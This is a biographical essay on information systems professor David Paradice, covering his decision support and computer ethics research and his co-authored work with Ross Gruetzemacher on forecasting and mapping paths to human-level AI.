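# David Paradice: from decision support research to AI forecasting

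## Paradice's career and academic field

David B. Paradice is an American scholar of information systems, the business-school discipline that studies how organisations build and use computer systems. He taught at Texas A&M, Florida State and Auburn over about four decades. He wrote mostly about software that helps managers work out what their problem is, and also about the ethics of such systems. He held an endowed chair at Auburn's Harbert College of Business from 2015. The college announced his retirement in October 2026, in a story that also ran in the Opelika-Auburn News as *A storied career* (2026).

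At Auburn, Paradice was the doctoral advisor of Ross Gruetzemacher, who studied how to forecast AI, and the two published together. The entry *David B. Paradice* in dblp, a catalogue of computer science publications, lists three of their forecasting papers, all from 2019. Two are about ways of mapping the routes by which AI might come to match human abilities. The third, written with Kang Bok Lee, reports a 2018 survey of AI researchers. It is the main reason Paradice, a business-school professor, appears in the literature on AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability). The three papers are a small share of his dblp list, which runs from 1986 to 2022, and most of the rest has nothing to do with predicting AI.

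### The field and its terms

Information systems (IS) is closely related to computer science, but while a computer scientist may study how to make a database faster, an IS researcher is more likely to study why the sales staff ignore it and keep their own spreadsheets. Many American universities call the subject management information systems, or MIS. Paradice earned his doctorate in MIS and later ran a department of that name in Florida.

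A decision support system (DSS) is software that helps a person make a decision without making it for them. For example, a planner at an electricity company might use a DSS to see how changing the assumed price of gas affects the cost of running each power station. The planner still decides which stations to run.

Paradice's interest in decision support software centered on problem formulation, which means working out what a problem is and what causes it before choosing a solution. A manager who sees sales falling may start comparing advertising campaigns when the real trouble is late deliveries, and even the best comparison will not help. Paradice made the general argument in a 2008 chapter, *Decision Support and Problem Formulation Activity*. In its abstract, which appears in IGI Global's author profile *David Paradice*, he acknowledges that the final choice matters but suggests that the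 early stages of a decision may be even more critical. When the Harbert College of Business interviewed him on his arrival at Auburn, he said more bluntly that good statistics cannot rescue a badly chosen question because "you've solved the wrong problem."

One term needed to understand the later papers with Gruetzemacher is expert elicitation, which means collecting specialists' judgements in a structured form, often as probabilities. Forecasters use it when they have no past cases to count. An insurer can estimate next year's car accidents from last year's, but human-level AI has no precedent, so forecasters ask the people who build AI systems what they expect.

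Human-level AI (HLAI) is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. Writers often use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing, and the titles of the 2019 mapping papers contain one term each. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and in the 2018 survey paper it means AI that transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of economically useful work. AI could be transformative without being human-level, since a large collection of specialised programs might take over half of that work even if no single program could do what an ordinary person does.

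There is a little evidence that Paradice's forecasting papers grew out of his older research, but not enough to establish it. Software for problem formulation depends on what its users believe about their own business, and those beliefs may be wrong in systematic ways. Paradice's earliest article in dblp, written with James F. Courtney in 1986, was about how to control bias in what users of management software assert to the system. Anyone who surveys experts about AI faces a similar problem.

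### Education and the years before Auburn

According to the Harbert College of Business directory entry *David Paradice*, Paradice earned a bachelor's degree in information and computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1978 and a master's in industrial management there in 1979. He completed a doctorate in business administration at Texas Tech University in 1986, specializing in management information systems.

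Before becoming an academic, Paradice worked as a programmer and consultant at Energy Management Associates. According to the Harbert College of Business, he was on a team there that implemented one of the first interactive decision support systems in the electric utility industry. Users of an interactive system could query the program directly and try again, whereas the older practice was to submit a job and wait for a printed report. He most likely did this work in the seven years between his master's degree and his doctorate. He had therefore helped build a decision support system before he published anything about them, and he later returned to practical work. In his blog profile, *David Paradice*, he mentions designing and implementing such systems as a consultant for electric utilities and healthcare, and serving on several corporate advisory boards.

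The same profile gives the lengths of Paradice's first two academic appointments, 14 years at Texas A&M and 15 at Florida State, but not the dates. We can work these out fairly safely by counting back from his arrival at Auburn. The college introduced him and Glenn Richey as eminent scholars who had joined in the same fall, and a later notice from the Harbert College of Business puts Richey's arrival in 2015. This agrees with the dean's report for 2014–2015, *The Shareholder* by the Harbert College of Business, in which the college was still looking for an eminent scholar in business analytics to start in 2015. Counting back from 2015 puts his move to Florida State in 2000 and his start at Texas A&M in 1986, the year of his doctorate. The lack of a gap between the doctorate and the first appointment supports these dates, though Paradice may have rounded both figures and the move to Florida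 could be a year off in either direction.

From about 1986 to about 2000, Paradice was a young professor at Texas A&M, where he worked with Courtney on programs that helped managers diagnose business problems. By the late 1990s the two were also writing about how organisations learn and remember. Their joint articles listed in dblp date from 1986 to 2012.

At Florida State, from about 2000 to 2015, he moved into administration. He chaired the MIS department, then served as associate dean for undergraduate programs and as senior associate dean for all of the business school's academic programs. His biographies also list a centre directorship and a teaching award, without naming the university for either.

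### Auburn, 2015 to 2026

The post that brought Paradice to Alabama resulted from a gift by Raymond J. Harbert, an investment manager who graduated from Auburn in 1982. In June 2013 Harbert committed $40 million to Auburn's college of business, which then took his name. Of this, $25 million was an outright gift and $15 million was a challenge fund to match other donations. In *The Shareholder*, the college listed the search for eminent scholars in supply chain, finance and business analytics first among the things the $25 million had paid for. An eminent scholar at Auburn holds a senior endowed chair. The donor's money lets the college offer more than an ordinary salary and so recruit established people from elsewhere.

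Paradice came to Auburn as Eminent Scholar in Business Analytics, the business use of data and statistics, and chair of the Department of Aviation and Supply Chain Management. The department also housed business analytics and his own field, information systems. He told the college that he wanted to bring those two programs up to the level of supply chain and make Auburn the first choice for anyone who wanted a career in aviation. Dianne Hall, who had been publishing with him since 2001, was already a professor at the college. So were Casey Cegielski, Chetan Sankar and Shashank Rao, who all later wrote papers with him.

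His titles over the next eleven years are confusing unless one knows that the departments themselves changed.

Sometime after 2015 he became chair of the Department of Systems and Technology. The blog profile and an undated college brochure, *David Paradice* by the Harbert College of Business, both give him that title. His term had ended by August 2020, when *Harbert College announces new department chairs for 2020* (McAdory, 2020) introduced Uzma Raja, from the University of Alabama, as the new chair. The same announcement named Richey chair of Supply Chain Management, by then a separate department. Raja's department was later renamed Business Analytics and Information Systems, and it was Paradice's home department in his last years at Auburn.

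He then returned to administration in a field slightly outside his own. *Harbert College's Department Chairs*, an undated list by the Harbert College of Business, lists him as interim chair of Supply Chain Management, with Raja still chairing Business Analytics and Information Systems. The college's directory also listed him in that interim post in 2026, and gave his title as Harbert Eminent Scholar in Information Systems and Analytics, a slight change from the earlier wording. On 29 May 2026, Schmitt (2026) announced in *Prominent scholar Dobrzykowski to lead supply chain management department* the appointment of David Dobrzykowski, from the University of Arkansas, as permanent chair.

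News of Paradice's retirement came less than five months later, on 12 October 2026, so descriptions of him as a serving department chair, which are still easy to find, are out of date. In the summary that the Opelika-Auburn News published, the college credited him with shaping its business analytics programs, mentoring students and serving in leadership roles. The college was his employer, so its farewell story was bound to be favorable. AI forecasting is not among the three contributions, and the first, shaping the analytics programs, is close to what he said in 2015 that he had come to do.

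### Editing, doctoral committees and publications

Paradice took his best-known editorial post late in his career. On 27 July 2020, McAdory (2020) reported in *Business professor named editor at Foundations and Trends in Information Systems* that he had become the journal's editor-in-chief. The journal publishes very long review articles, each surveying a whole area of research. Paradice and four co-authors had published a 120-page review there in 2018 on how information systems researchers handle ethical issues. Commenting on his appointment, he said that people had moved their meetings, shopping and bills online during the pandemic, and that the world would need well-educated people to build, test and run the systems they now relied on. He thought this was good for information systems programs.

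He had edited books before that, mostly while at Florida State. *Inquiring Organizations* (2005), edited with Courtney and John Haynes, drew on the systems theorist C. West Churchman's ideas about how different kinds of system produce knowledge. *Emerging Systems Approaches in Information Technologies* followed in 2010. *Decision Support* (2011), which he edited with Daniel Power, Ramesh Sharda and two others, examined the state of DSS research as a discipline.

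The college also says that he served on more than 50 doctoral dissertation committees. In an American university, a dissertation committee is the panel of professors who approve a student's research plan and examine the finished dissertation. One member, the advisor, supervises the work from day to day, while the others read, criticise and vote on it. The total may therefore include students he did not advise. He was Gruetzemacher's advisor, a much larger role than ordinary committee service.

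When Paradice arrived in 2015, the college credited him with more than 50 articles on how information systems can help managers formulate problems. It gave the same number in 2026, with "book chapters" added. He published about ten more papers in between, so the figure is best taken as a minimum that nobody updated. The description of the subject is also too narrow. His dblp list has a core of work on problem formulation, but it also includes articles on knowledge management, trust in online shops, companies' Facebook pages, the adoption of blockchain, and the detection of lung nodules in CT scans. He wrote the lung nodule article, which applied deep learning, with Gruetzemacher and Ashish Gupta in 2018, a year before the forecasting papers appeared.

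## Research on decision support and on ethics in information systems

In papers from 1986 to 1993, Paradice and James Courtney described diagnostic programs for managers that were AI by the standards of the time. The best-known AI products of the 1980s were expert systems, which stored what a specialist knew about a subject and applied it to new cases. In *Causal and Non-causal Relationships and Dynamic Model Construction* (1987), Paradice and Courtney noted that expert systems had succeeded outside management and described their continuing work on a prototype for managers.

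Managers are difficult to use as experts, though, because they often cannot test their beliefs about causes. An engineer who thinks a worn bearing is causing a vibration can replace the bearing and see whether the vibration stops, but a manager who thinks extra staff cause extra sales cannot run the same year again without them. Paradice and Courtney (1986), in *Controlling Bias in User Assertions in Expert Decision Support Systems*, started from the premise that even experienced managers may hold biased beliefs about causes. An expert system that stored those beliefs unchecked would base its advice on them.

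### Programs that tested managers' beliefs

Paradice and Courtney had the program check each claim as the manager entered it. Suppose the manager claims that staffing affects sales. The program applies path analysis to the company's past figures. This statistical method estimates how strongly one variable directly affects another after allowing for the other causes in the model. If the figures support the claim, the program adds the link to its knowledge base. As the manager enters more claims, the links form a network of causes and effects. Paradice returned to such networks decades later in his forecasting papers.

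An invented example shows why a simple correlation is not enough. A chain of shops has monthly figures for staffing, advertising and sales. Staffing and sales correlate at 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which looks like good support for the manager. But the chain tends to hire when it advertises, so advertising correlates at 0.80 with staffing, and it also correlates at 0.60 with sales. If advertising drives both of the others, the direct path from staffing to sales is

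$$\frac{0.50 - 0.80 \times 0.60}{1 - 0.80^2} = \frac{0.02}{0.36} \approx 0.06.$$

The same method gives about 0.56 for the path from advertising to sales. Advertising therefore accounts for about 0.44 (0.80 × 0.56) of the original 0.50, leaving only 0.06 for staffing. With five years of monthly figures, the standard error on that 0.06 would be about 0.18, so the program would have no statistical grounds for accepting the claim. The chain would need roughly 180 years of monthly figures to distinguish an effect that small from zero.

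Paradice and Courtney recognised that a true claim may lack statistical support, so they let the manager add a link to the knowledge base even when the test rejects it. This seems right, since a company that has never changed its prices has no data on what a price change does. The program also keeps rejected claims in what Paradice and Courtney called a "rejection base" and tests them again later, when new figures may have changed the result. Their stated aim was to help the manager learn what really causes what. The obvious weakness is that the most confident managers are the most likely to override the test, and some of them will be wrong.

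A harder problem is that the test can only allow for causes that are in the database. Suppose the shop chain had never recorded its advertising. The program would then have only the 0.50, which over 60 months is far too strong to be chance, and it would accept the manager's claim. *Instance-Specific Causal Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, a dissertation on inferring causes from data, still gives this difficulty as a reason for developing new methods, because unmeasured variables can create statistical dependencies that an analyst must then distinguish from direct causation.

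In path analysis, the user also chooses the direction of each arrow. The correlations in the example fit equally well if hiring comes first, so that more staff lead the chain to advertise more and the advertising increases sales. In that case, the direct path from staffing to sales is still 0.06, but staffing has a total effect of 0.50, nearly all of it through advertising, and the manager was right that hiring raises sales. The three correlations cannot show which explanation is correct without knowledge of how the company works.

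Mohammed, Courtney and Paradice (1988), in *A prototype DSS for structuring and diagnosing managerial problems*, described how to use a causal network after something has gone wrong. The user sets bounds on important figures, such as a minimum of $2 million for monthly sales. When a figure leaves its bounds, the program works back through the network to look for possible causes. In the shop chain, it might find that advertising is normal and diagnose slow deliveries as the cause. If nothing in the network explains the fall, Mohammed and colleagues concluded, the user's model is deficient. The user can then try to build a better one through what-if analysis, which means changing an assumption and recalculating. The method therefore gave managers a second check on their beliefs, because a bad month could expose a wrong list of causes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

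A Texas Tech University dissertation, *Causal modeling as a basis for the design of an intelligent business problem formulation system*, gives some evidence of how well such a program worked. The dissertation is very probably Paradice's own. He took his doctorate in the same field at Texas Tech in 1986, and the dissertation's prototype lets a user test and store causal claims much as the 1986 article describes. The attribution is inferred from these similarities, not taken from a title page.

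The prototype worked on data from a management simulation game, in which players run an imaginary company. The researcher, possibly Paradice, could check which relationships were real by looking at the game's program code. He compared the prototype's findings with those of students in an earlier study. The two agreed on about 70% of the relationships. Of the other 30%, the students were right about a third, the prototype was right about a third, and the rest were too vague to judge.

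The result is modest, because the program did no better than the students where they disagreed, and both may have been wrong on some of the 70%. The game was also easier to analyze than a real company, because its rules stayed fixed while real customers and competitors change. Still, only the program was right on about a tenth of all the relationships, and only the students were right on about another tenth. A manager and a program that checked each other might do better than either alone, which is a decent argument for letting the program test relationships and the manager override it.

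The prototype also included a rudimentary process for discovering relationships that the user had not suggested. Billman (1989) studied this subject in a doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M, *Automated discovery of causal relationships in managerial problem domains*, with Paradice on the committee. Automatic discovery avoids the manager's bias, but the manager is also the person most likely to notice that an important cause is missing from the database.

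### Ethics questionnaires and their critics

Around 1990 Paradice began to study how people who work with information systems judge right and wrong. For his first paper on this, he gave 12 short scenarios to students majoring in MIS and to students who were not. He concluded that the MIS students had a stronger sense of professional responsibility and that the others were more tolerant of software piracy. In *Ethics of Computer Use*, Lorents, Maris and colleagues (2006) summarized the study and criticized it for lacking rigorous statistical analysis. They also cited another 1990 study, by Im and Hartman, that could not confirm a difference between the two groups.

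The following year, in *The ethical decision-making processes of information systems workers*, Paradice and Dejoie (1991) compared MIS majors with students in other business subjects using a different measure, the Defining Issues Test. This standard psychological questionnaire about moral reasoning presents a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and a list of considerations for the student to rate and rank. The score depends on which considerations the student finds important, not on whether the student thinks the man should steal.

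Paradice and Dejoie found that the MIS majors showed more "socially-oriented" decision-making processes than the other students. They also cautiously concluded that the presence of a computer system in a dilemma may change how people reason about it.

They refused to say that either group made more ethical decisions, and the test could not have supported such a claim. Two students may agree that the man should steal the drug, one because he would be lonely without his wife and the other because a life matters more than property. The test would score their reasoning differently even though they made the same decision.

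Despite the title, the subjects were students rather than workers. Paradice and Dejoie thought the results would very likely carry over to MIS professionals, because adults' scores on the test had correlated highly with their level of education in similar studies. A student about to graduate should therefore score much like an employee with the same degree.

This is a fair reply about education, but work may also change people. Lorents and colleagues cited research in which people with more experience in information systems judged more strictly than students did. Students in such studies thought it acceptable to release software with bugs, or to cut testing so that a project finished on time. These were judgments of particular acts rather than scores for reasoning, so they do not directly contradict the 1991 result, but they make it risky to treat students as stand-ins for professionals.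 Paradice did later study professionals, and ProQuest lists a 1996 article he wrote with Ken Udas and William Fuerst on the ethical perceptions of MIS professionals in the public sector.

*Insights Regarding the Applicability of the Defining Issues Test* (2016), a review that pooled results from accounting students, noted that studies using the test had often produced conflicting results and that the test may not capture every part of ethical judgement. However, Woodward, Davis and Hodis gave a newer version of the test to 122 information technology students and found that the scores correlated with the students' ethical decisions in 21 short cases about computing. This supports the test to some degree, although the students did not face the risks of a real decision, such as losing a job.

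The evidence that computing students differ from other students looks weaker still. Peslak found that, overall, information technology students judged unethical practices no differently from general education students. The 1991 difference may have been real but limited to reasoning, which Peslak did not set out to measure. It may equally have been particular to the students who took part.

Paradice's scenarios stayed in use longer than his conclusions did. Lorents and colleagues adapted them for 67 students, varying the motive while keeping the act the same. In one scenario, a student finds a security loophole in a university computer, reports it, and goes on reading other students' records for two weeks until someone fixes it. About 28% of respondents called searching for the loophole very unethical, and about 70% said the same about reading the records. In another, a graduate keeps software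 licensed only for students. Respondents judged this more harshly when she used it in a business than for charity work.

### Values in decision support

In 2005 Paradice published a paper with Bongsug Chae, Courtney and Carol Cagle on, in the words of its title, "incorporating an ethical perspective into problem formulation" and the implications for the design of decision support systems. The method of the 1980s lacked such a perspective. A manager chose which figures to watch and set their bounds, and the program looked for causes of whatever went out of bounds. If the manager was watching sales but not warehouse injuries, the program could diagnose the sales figures very well and miss the injuries entirely. It may be too late to consider whose problems were left out once people are comparing solutions.

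*Investigating Value-Based Decision Bias and Mediation* (Hall and Paradice, 2007) uses the example of a city council deciding where to put a homeless shelter. Some members want it near jobs, and others near a vocational training center. Others want it near a hospital because they think many homeless people need medical treatment before they can learn or work. Business owners and suburban residents each want it somewhere else. The council members disagree about the location because they disagree about what homeless people need, and so about what the problem is. Hall and Paradice wanted software that would lead people to ask whether they were trying to fix the right problem.

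They tested a simple version of such software on undergraduates at a large university in the southwestern United States. Each student had $500,000 to divide among six community programs. Each program matched one of six values in a standard questionnaire: society, religion, power, aesthetics, theory and pragmatism. The students then repeated the task with six new programs. Between the two rounds, some students, chosen at random, used a version of the software that required them to write down both good and bad points of a problem or option. The rest used an identical system without that step.

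In the first round, both groups gave money in line with their own values. Religion ranked highest among these students, and the religious program received the most money, while the aesthetic program received little. In the second round, the students who had not been through the extra step of writing down good and bad points divided the money much as before. Those who had spread it more evenly, although the religious program still received the most.

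Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the extra step caused the change, but it is much less clear that the change was an improvement. In 1986 "bias" meant a mistaken belief about causes, which could be checked at least partly against the company's records. By 2007 it meant that people's values narrowed what they considered, and there is no record of how much money a religious charity ought to get. A student who thinks hard about both sides and still gives most of the money to one program has not obviously made a mistake. Some students may also have taken the exercise as a hint to spread the money around. Hall and Paradice wrote that system design can "manipulate" actions based on values. They meant this as good news for organisations, but a company could use the same technique to persuade its staff to set aside their moral objections.

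Hall and Paradice defended their use of students in a different way from the 1991 paper. They chose undergraduates partly because students have little experience of handing out public money, which put them in the position of a manager facing an unfamiliar and difficult task. They added that people form their values early and that value questionnaires work reliably from high school age onward. I find this more convincing than

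 the argument from education, because the task called for no professional knowledge. The choice of university matters more: Hall and Paradice noted that it had recently been named the most conservative campus in the country, which may help to explain why the religious program stayed on top. Paradice took up the subject again with Bryan Hosack in 2014, in a study that dblp lists under a title about increasing the match between people's values and their decisions. In 2007 the software had loosened that match.

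### The 2018 review of ethics research

Paradice's largest work on ethics is *A Review of Ethical Issue Considerations in the Information Systems Research Literature* (Paradice, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), which summarizes 145 papers from eight leading journals in the field. The oldest of these journals began in 1977.

The review starts from the work of Richard Mason, a student of C. West Churchman. In 1986 Mason named four ethical issues of the information age: privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility. He argued that information systems should not unduly invade privacy, should be accurate, should protect intellectual property, and should be open to everyone who needs them to take part in society. Mason relied on anecdotes. The review examines how researchers had since responded to his challenge.

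Paradice and colleagues sorted the papers into sixteen categories, including codes of ethics, design, government, piracy, privacy, security and trust. They found that early work had concentrated on codes of ethics and general notions of behavior, and that later researchers had built more sophisticated models of piracy, privacy and security. Work on theory had been steady for ten years. Researchers had also continued to examine their obligations to the people they studied and to the readers of their results. The chapters on these obligations and on piracy are the two longest in the review.

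Paradice and colleagues warned that a paper can occasionally be hard to place in a single category, and gave the example of a paper on how to design secure systems, which could go under either design or security. The review left out *Information & Management*, the *Journal of Business Ethics* and *Decision Support Systems*, where Paradice had published his own ethics papers of 1990, 1991, 1996 and 2005. It is therefore a good guide to what the field's most prestigious journals published, but it misses part of what information systems researchers wrote about ethics, including most of Paradice's own work on the subject.

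Paradice and colleagues based their research agenda on topics from the papers they had read and their own suggestions about ethical concerns in an increasingly networked world. None of the sixteen categories is about AI, although Paradice was working with Gruetzemacher on a survey of AI researchers that same year.

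## Supervising Ross Gruetzemacher and writing about AI

Ross Gruetzemacher came to business analytics from engineering. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he had a degree in mechanical engineering, a master's in computational fluid dynamics and a year's experience as a data scientist before his doctorate at Auburn. His first joint paper with Paradice was about medical engineering and did not involve forecasting.

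In *3D deep learning for detecting pulmonary nodules in CT scans* (2018), Gruetzemacher, Gupta and Paradice built a system from two neural networks and trained and tested it on 888 scans from a public collection. The first network marked everything that might be a nodule, a small growth in the lung that is sometimes an early cancer. It found 94.77% of the real nodules but also marked about 30 other things per scan, which would waste a lot of a radiologist's time. The second network checked the marked spots, keeping 94.21% of the real nodules among them and cutting the false alarms to about 1.8 per scan. A nodule had to pass both networks, so the overall detection rate was about 89.3% (0.9477 × 0.9421).

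Some other systems found slightly more nodules but raised more false alarms, according to *AI spots lung nodules on CT, with low false-positive rate* (2018), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The report names Ashish Gupta as the research leader. Gruetzemacher is the first author and Paradice the last, but Paradice's contribution is unknown. The team planned to work next on estimating how likely a nodule is to be malignant. Other researchers have since made progress on this, and a recent system matched clinicians with as little as 20% of the training data, according to RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*.

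### Who chose the subject

The interest in AI's future was probably Gruetzemacher's. In February 2018, six months before the lung paper came out, he had a paper of his own, *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, at a conference on AI and ethics in New Orleans. Paradice had spent three decades on other subjects. After his doctorate, Gruetzemacher told the Foresight Institute that he is an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that he tries to choose research that matters most for humanity's long-term future. This is only indirect evidence of what he wanted as a student. But according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a profile by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, he travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for his doctorate, which few students would do for a topic their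 advisor had chosen for them.

The term "wicked problems" in the title of the 2018 conference paper is a small hint that Paradice also influenced Gruetzemacher. A wicked problem is one that people cannot agree on how to state. The idea is central to the literature on problem formulation, and C. West Churchman, on whose ideas Paradice had edited a book, introduced the term to management readers in 1967. But policy researchers also use it widely, so Gruetzemacher could have found it elsewhere.

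Paradice supervised Gruetzemacher's (2020) dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on how best to forecast such AI. Gruetzemacher tried several methods, including the 2018 survey, interviews, statistics on published research and repeated rounds of expert questionnaires, and concluded that forecasters need to combine expert judgment, statistics and scenarios. The other committee members were Kang Bok Lee, Dianne Hall and Kelly Rainer.

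Gruetzemacher published some of this research without Paradice. He was the only author of *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which sets out the combined approach. That year he also wrote *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* with Jess Whittlestone. He then wrote a research agenda for the field with four other co-authors. It appeared as a preprint, *Forecasting AI Progress*, in 2020 and as a journal article a year later.

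The agenda came out of the dissertation, so Paradice evidently did not put his name on everything his student wrote under him. He probably did some of the work on the papers that do carry his name. Neither of the two mapping papers they wrote together includes a breakdown of who did what, but Gruetzemacher counts their main idea, a class of methods he calls scenario mapping, among the original contributions of his dissertation, so he presumably did most of the thinking in them.

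### The 2009 workshop and the case for a map

Both mapping papers argue that AI researchers should map the possible routes to human-level AI. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) starts from a 2009 workshop at which 13 experts tried to agree on a series of steps from the AI of the day to human-level AI. They failed because each tended to recommend the route that suited their own research.

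The workshop produced seven milestones instead. Five were kinds of learning or understanding: playing a wide range of video games, following scenes and stories, learning what a preschool child learns, reading, and learning at school. The other two were practical tests. One, based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The other, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid to do.

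The organisers were disappointed. They compared human-level AI to a mountain peak with many ways up, the easiest of which is hard to pick out from the bottom. Their official account, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), was more positive and presented the milestones as the "broad outlines of a roadmap". Gruetzemacher and Paradice relied on two later books by Ben Goertzel for their account of the disappointment.

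They also thought the milestones were out of date. The workshop had laid them out on a grid, with a child's individual development along one axis and social development along the other. By 2019 AI systems could learn many video games, which cast doubt on 43.75% of the grid. Language models that could answer simple questions about a text raised the figure to arguably more than half. Because these percentages measure area on the grid, learning video games, which spans every level of development, counts for a great deal, and the coffee test counts for little however hard it is. Gruetzemacher and Paradice warned that it would be extreme to treat the figures as realistic measures of progress towards human-level AI, and equally extreme to ignore them.

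Other researchers had described routes without holding a workshop. In 2016, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed educating a machine in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher would set it tasks and reward it. Brenden Lake and colleagues listed ingredients they thought a humanlike machine would need, such as an infant's grasp of how objects move and what other people want. Gruetzemacher and Paradice admired both, but objected that neither group had graphed how the pieces depend on one another or searched systematically for other routes.

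### How scenario network mapping works

Their preferred remedy was scenario network mapping, which Dennis List introduced in 2005. In ordinary scenario planning, a company writes perhaps two to eight stories about the future and asks how it would cope with each. Scenario network mapping typically uses 30 to 50 smaller scenarios, each a piece of a possible future, and joins them with arrows from cause to effect. Planners can break any piece into smaller ones. If "a robot that can do housework" is too vague, they can replace it with a hand that can grip soft objects, a memory for where things belong, and so on.

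In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) adapted the method for AI and described the workshop in detail. They wanted 15 to 20 experts in one large room with plenty of wall space, for four sessions over as little as two days.

In the first session, the experts list the technologies behind current AI and vote on the most important recent milestones. They write each milestone on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet of paper, with smaller notes for its causes on the left and its results on the right. In the second session, one group works forward from current technology while another works backward from different ideas of what the finished AI might be. In the third, the facilitator connects the sheets with ribbon, the experts vote on what matters most, and small groups try to fill the gaps between the two halves. In the last, they finalize the map and add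 a second layer of milestones so that people can later track the field's progress along each route.

The forward and backward groups are the best part of this design. Researchers who only work forward tend to propose the next improvement to whatever they already have, and those who only work backward can end up with a list of wishes. A gap between the two groups' work shows where nobody knows how to connect them, which is useful even if nobody can fill it.

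### Fuzzy cognitive maps and other methods

Gruetzemacher and Paradice also considered fuzzy cognitive maps, which turn a network of causes into something a computer can run. Each concept has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). Each arrow has a weight, usually between −1 and 1, for how strongly one concept promotes or hinders another. The computer recalculates the values over and over until they settle. In a common version of the rule, the next value of concept $i$ is

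$$x_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,x_j(t)\Big),$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the arrow from concept $j$ to concept $i$, and $f$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The simplest $f$ changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose an expert draws a map with three concepts: computing power, how well AI can program, and the pace of AI research. The expert holds computing power at 0.9 and starts the other two at 0. Computing power improves programming, programming speeds up research, and research improves programming in return, each with a weight of 0.5. After one step, programming is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and research is still 0. After two steps, research is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. After three, programming is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.225, or about 0.56. The values settle at 0.6 for programming and 0.3 for research.

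A second expert thinks that research improves programming twice as strongly, and changes only that weight, from 0.5 to 1. Programming now settles at 0.9 and research at 0.45. The map shows exactly where the two experts disagree, so they can argue about a single arrow instead of the whole future of AI. But neither expert can learn from it when anything will happen, because the 0.9 is not a probability and the steps are not years. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher rated the quantitative value of fuzzy cognitive maps as limited and proposed his own method for cases that need probabilities.

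Gruetzemacher and Paradice also suggested two methods that could include more people than fit in a room. The first was the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. One commercial version has used up to 500 experts. The second was a wiki where researchers would describe every known design for human-level AI and link the parts that designs have in common. Gruetzemacher and Paradice hoped that a shared platform might combine the knowledge of people who try to build such AI with that of people who study its safety.

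### Could experts agree on a map?

Researchers can agree on a network more easily than on a single path, because a network can have one branch for those who expect human-level AI to come from copying the brain and another for those who expect it to come from language models. Neither group has to accept that the other is right. In this respect, the proposal resolves the main difficulty of 2009.

The experts would still have to agree on which technologies lead to which, and the workshop relies on votes for this. Participants put stickers on the items they favor, and the facilitator helps the group remove the unpopular ones. This is risky in a field where most people may be wrong about the route. Large neural networks trained on ordinary text would probably have received few stickers in 2009, but by 2019 they accounted for much of the progress that Gruetzemacher and Paradice cited.

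Averaging the weights in a fuzzy cognitive map has a similar flaw. One expert may believe that spending on language models brings human-level AI closer and give that arrow a weight of 0.6, while another believes that it diverts money from what is needed and gives the arrow −0.6. The average is 0, which removes the arrow, although both experts think the spending matters a great deal.

I think the lack of data is a more serious problem than the lack of agreement. In the 1980s Paradice and Courtney could at least check managers' beliefs about causes against company records. A map of routes to human-level AI would consist almost entirely of such beliefs, and there would be no records to test them against. The experts consulted for the research agenda in *Forecasting AI progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2021) seem to have shared some of this doubt. They wanted forecasters to consider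 many methods, and saw more promise in statistical ones, with expert judgment as a useful supplement.

There is little evidence that scenario network mapping would do better. Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that the best evidence for their techniques was the failure of the 2009 workshop, but that failure shows only that one method did not work once, with 13 people who mostly had their own designs to defend. Perhaps nobody in 2009 knew enough to draw a good map by any method. Gruetzemacher and Paradice have a stronger case for trying scenario network mapping, because even a modest chance of finding something that a whole field has overlooked is worth two days of 20 people's time.

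They did try it on a small scale, in one development workshop with early-career researchers before the second paper. They reported that most participants found the workshop "illuminating, enlightening and very valuable", which is encouraging but is little evidence that the map was any good. The second paper ends with a call for leading experts to make a new map. In his dissertation abstract a year later, Gruetzemacher wrote that he had developed and demonstrated two new mapping techniques, but he did not list a map by leading experts among the results. None appears in Paradice's later publications in dblp either, so the map they asked for was probably never made.

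### The review of language models

Gruetzemacher had moved to Wichita State University by the time he and Paradice finished their next paper on AI, a review for researchers in Paradice's field, information systems. In *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), they explained transformer language models and asked whether researchers in the field were using them. The review appeared first as a preprint and then in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2022.

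A transformer is a neural network that represents the meaning of each word as a set of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Older methods gave every word a fixed set of numbers, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Developers first train a transformer on a very large collection of text, often by hiding words and training it to predict them. Other people can then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a small set of their own documents. A researcher sorting customer complaints by topic can therefore start with a model that already handles English well, and needs perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 labelled examples.

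Gruetzemacher and Paradice searched three leading IS journals for papers from 2016 to 2020 that used text mining, the automatic analysis of large amounts of text. They kept 55 papers and recorded 14 features of each, such as the technique and the source of the text. They each coded every paper independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. This is the clearest record of what Paradice personally did in any of his AI papers with Gruetzemacher.

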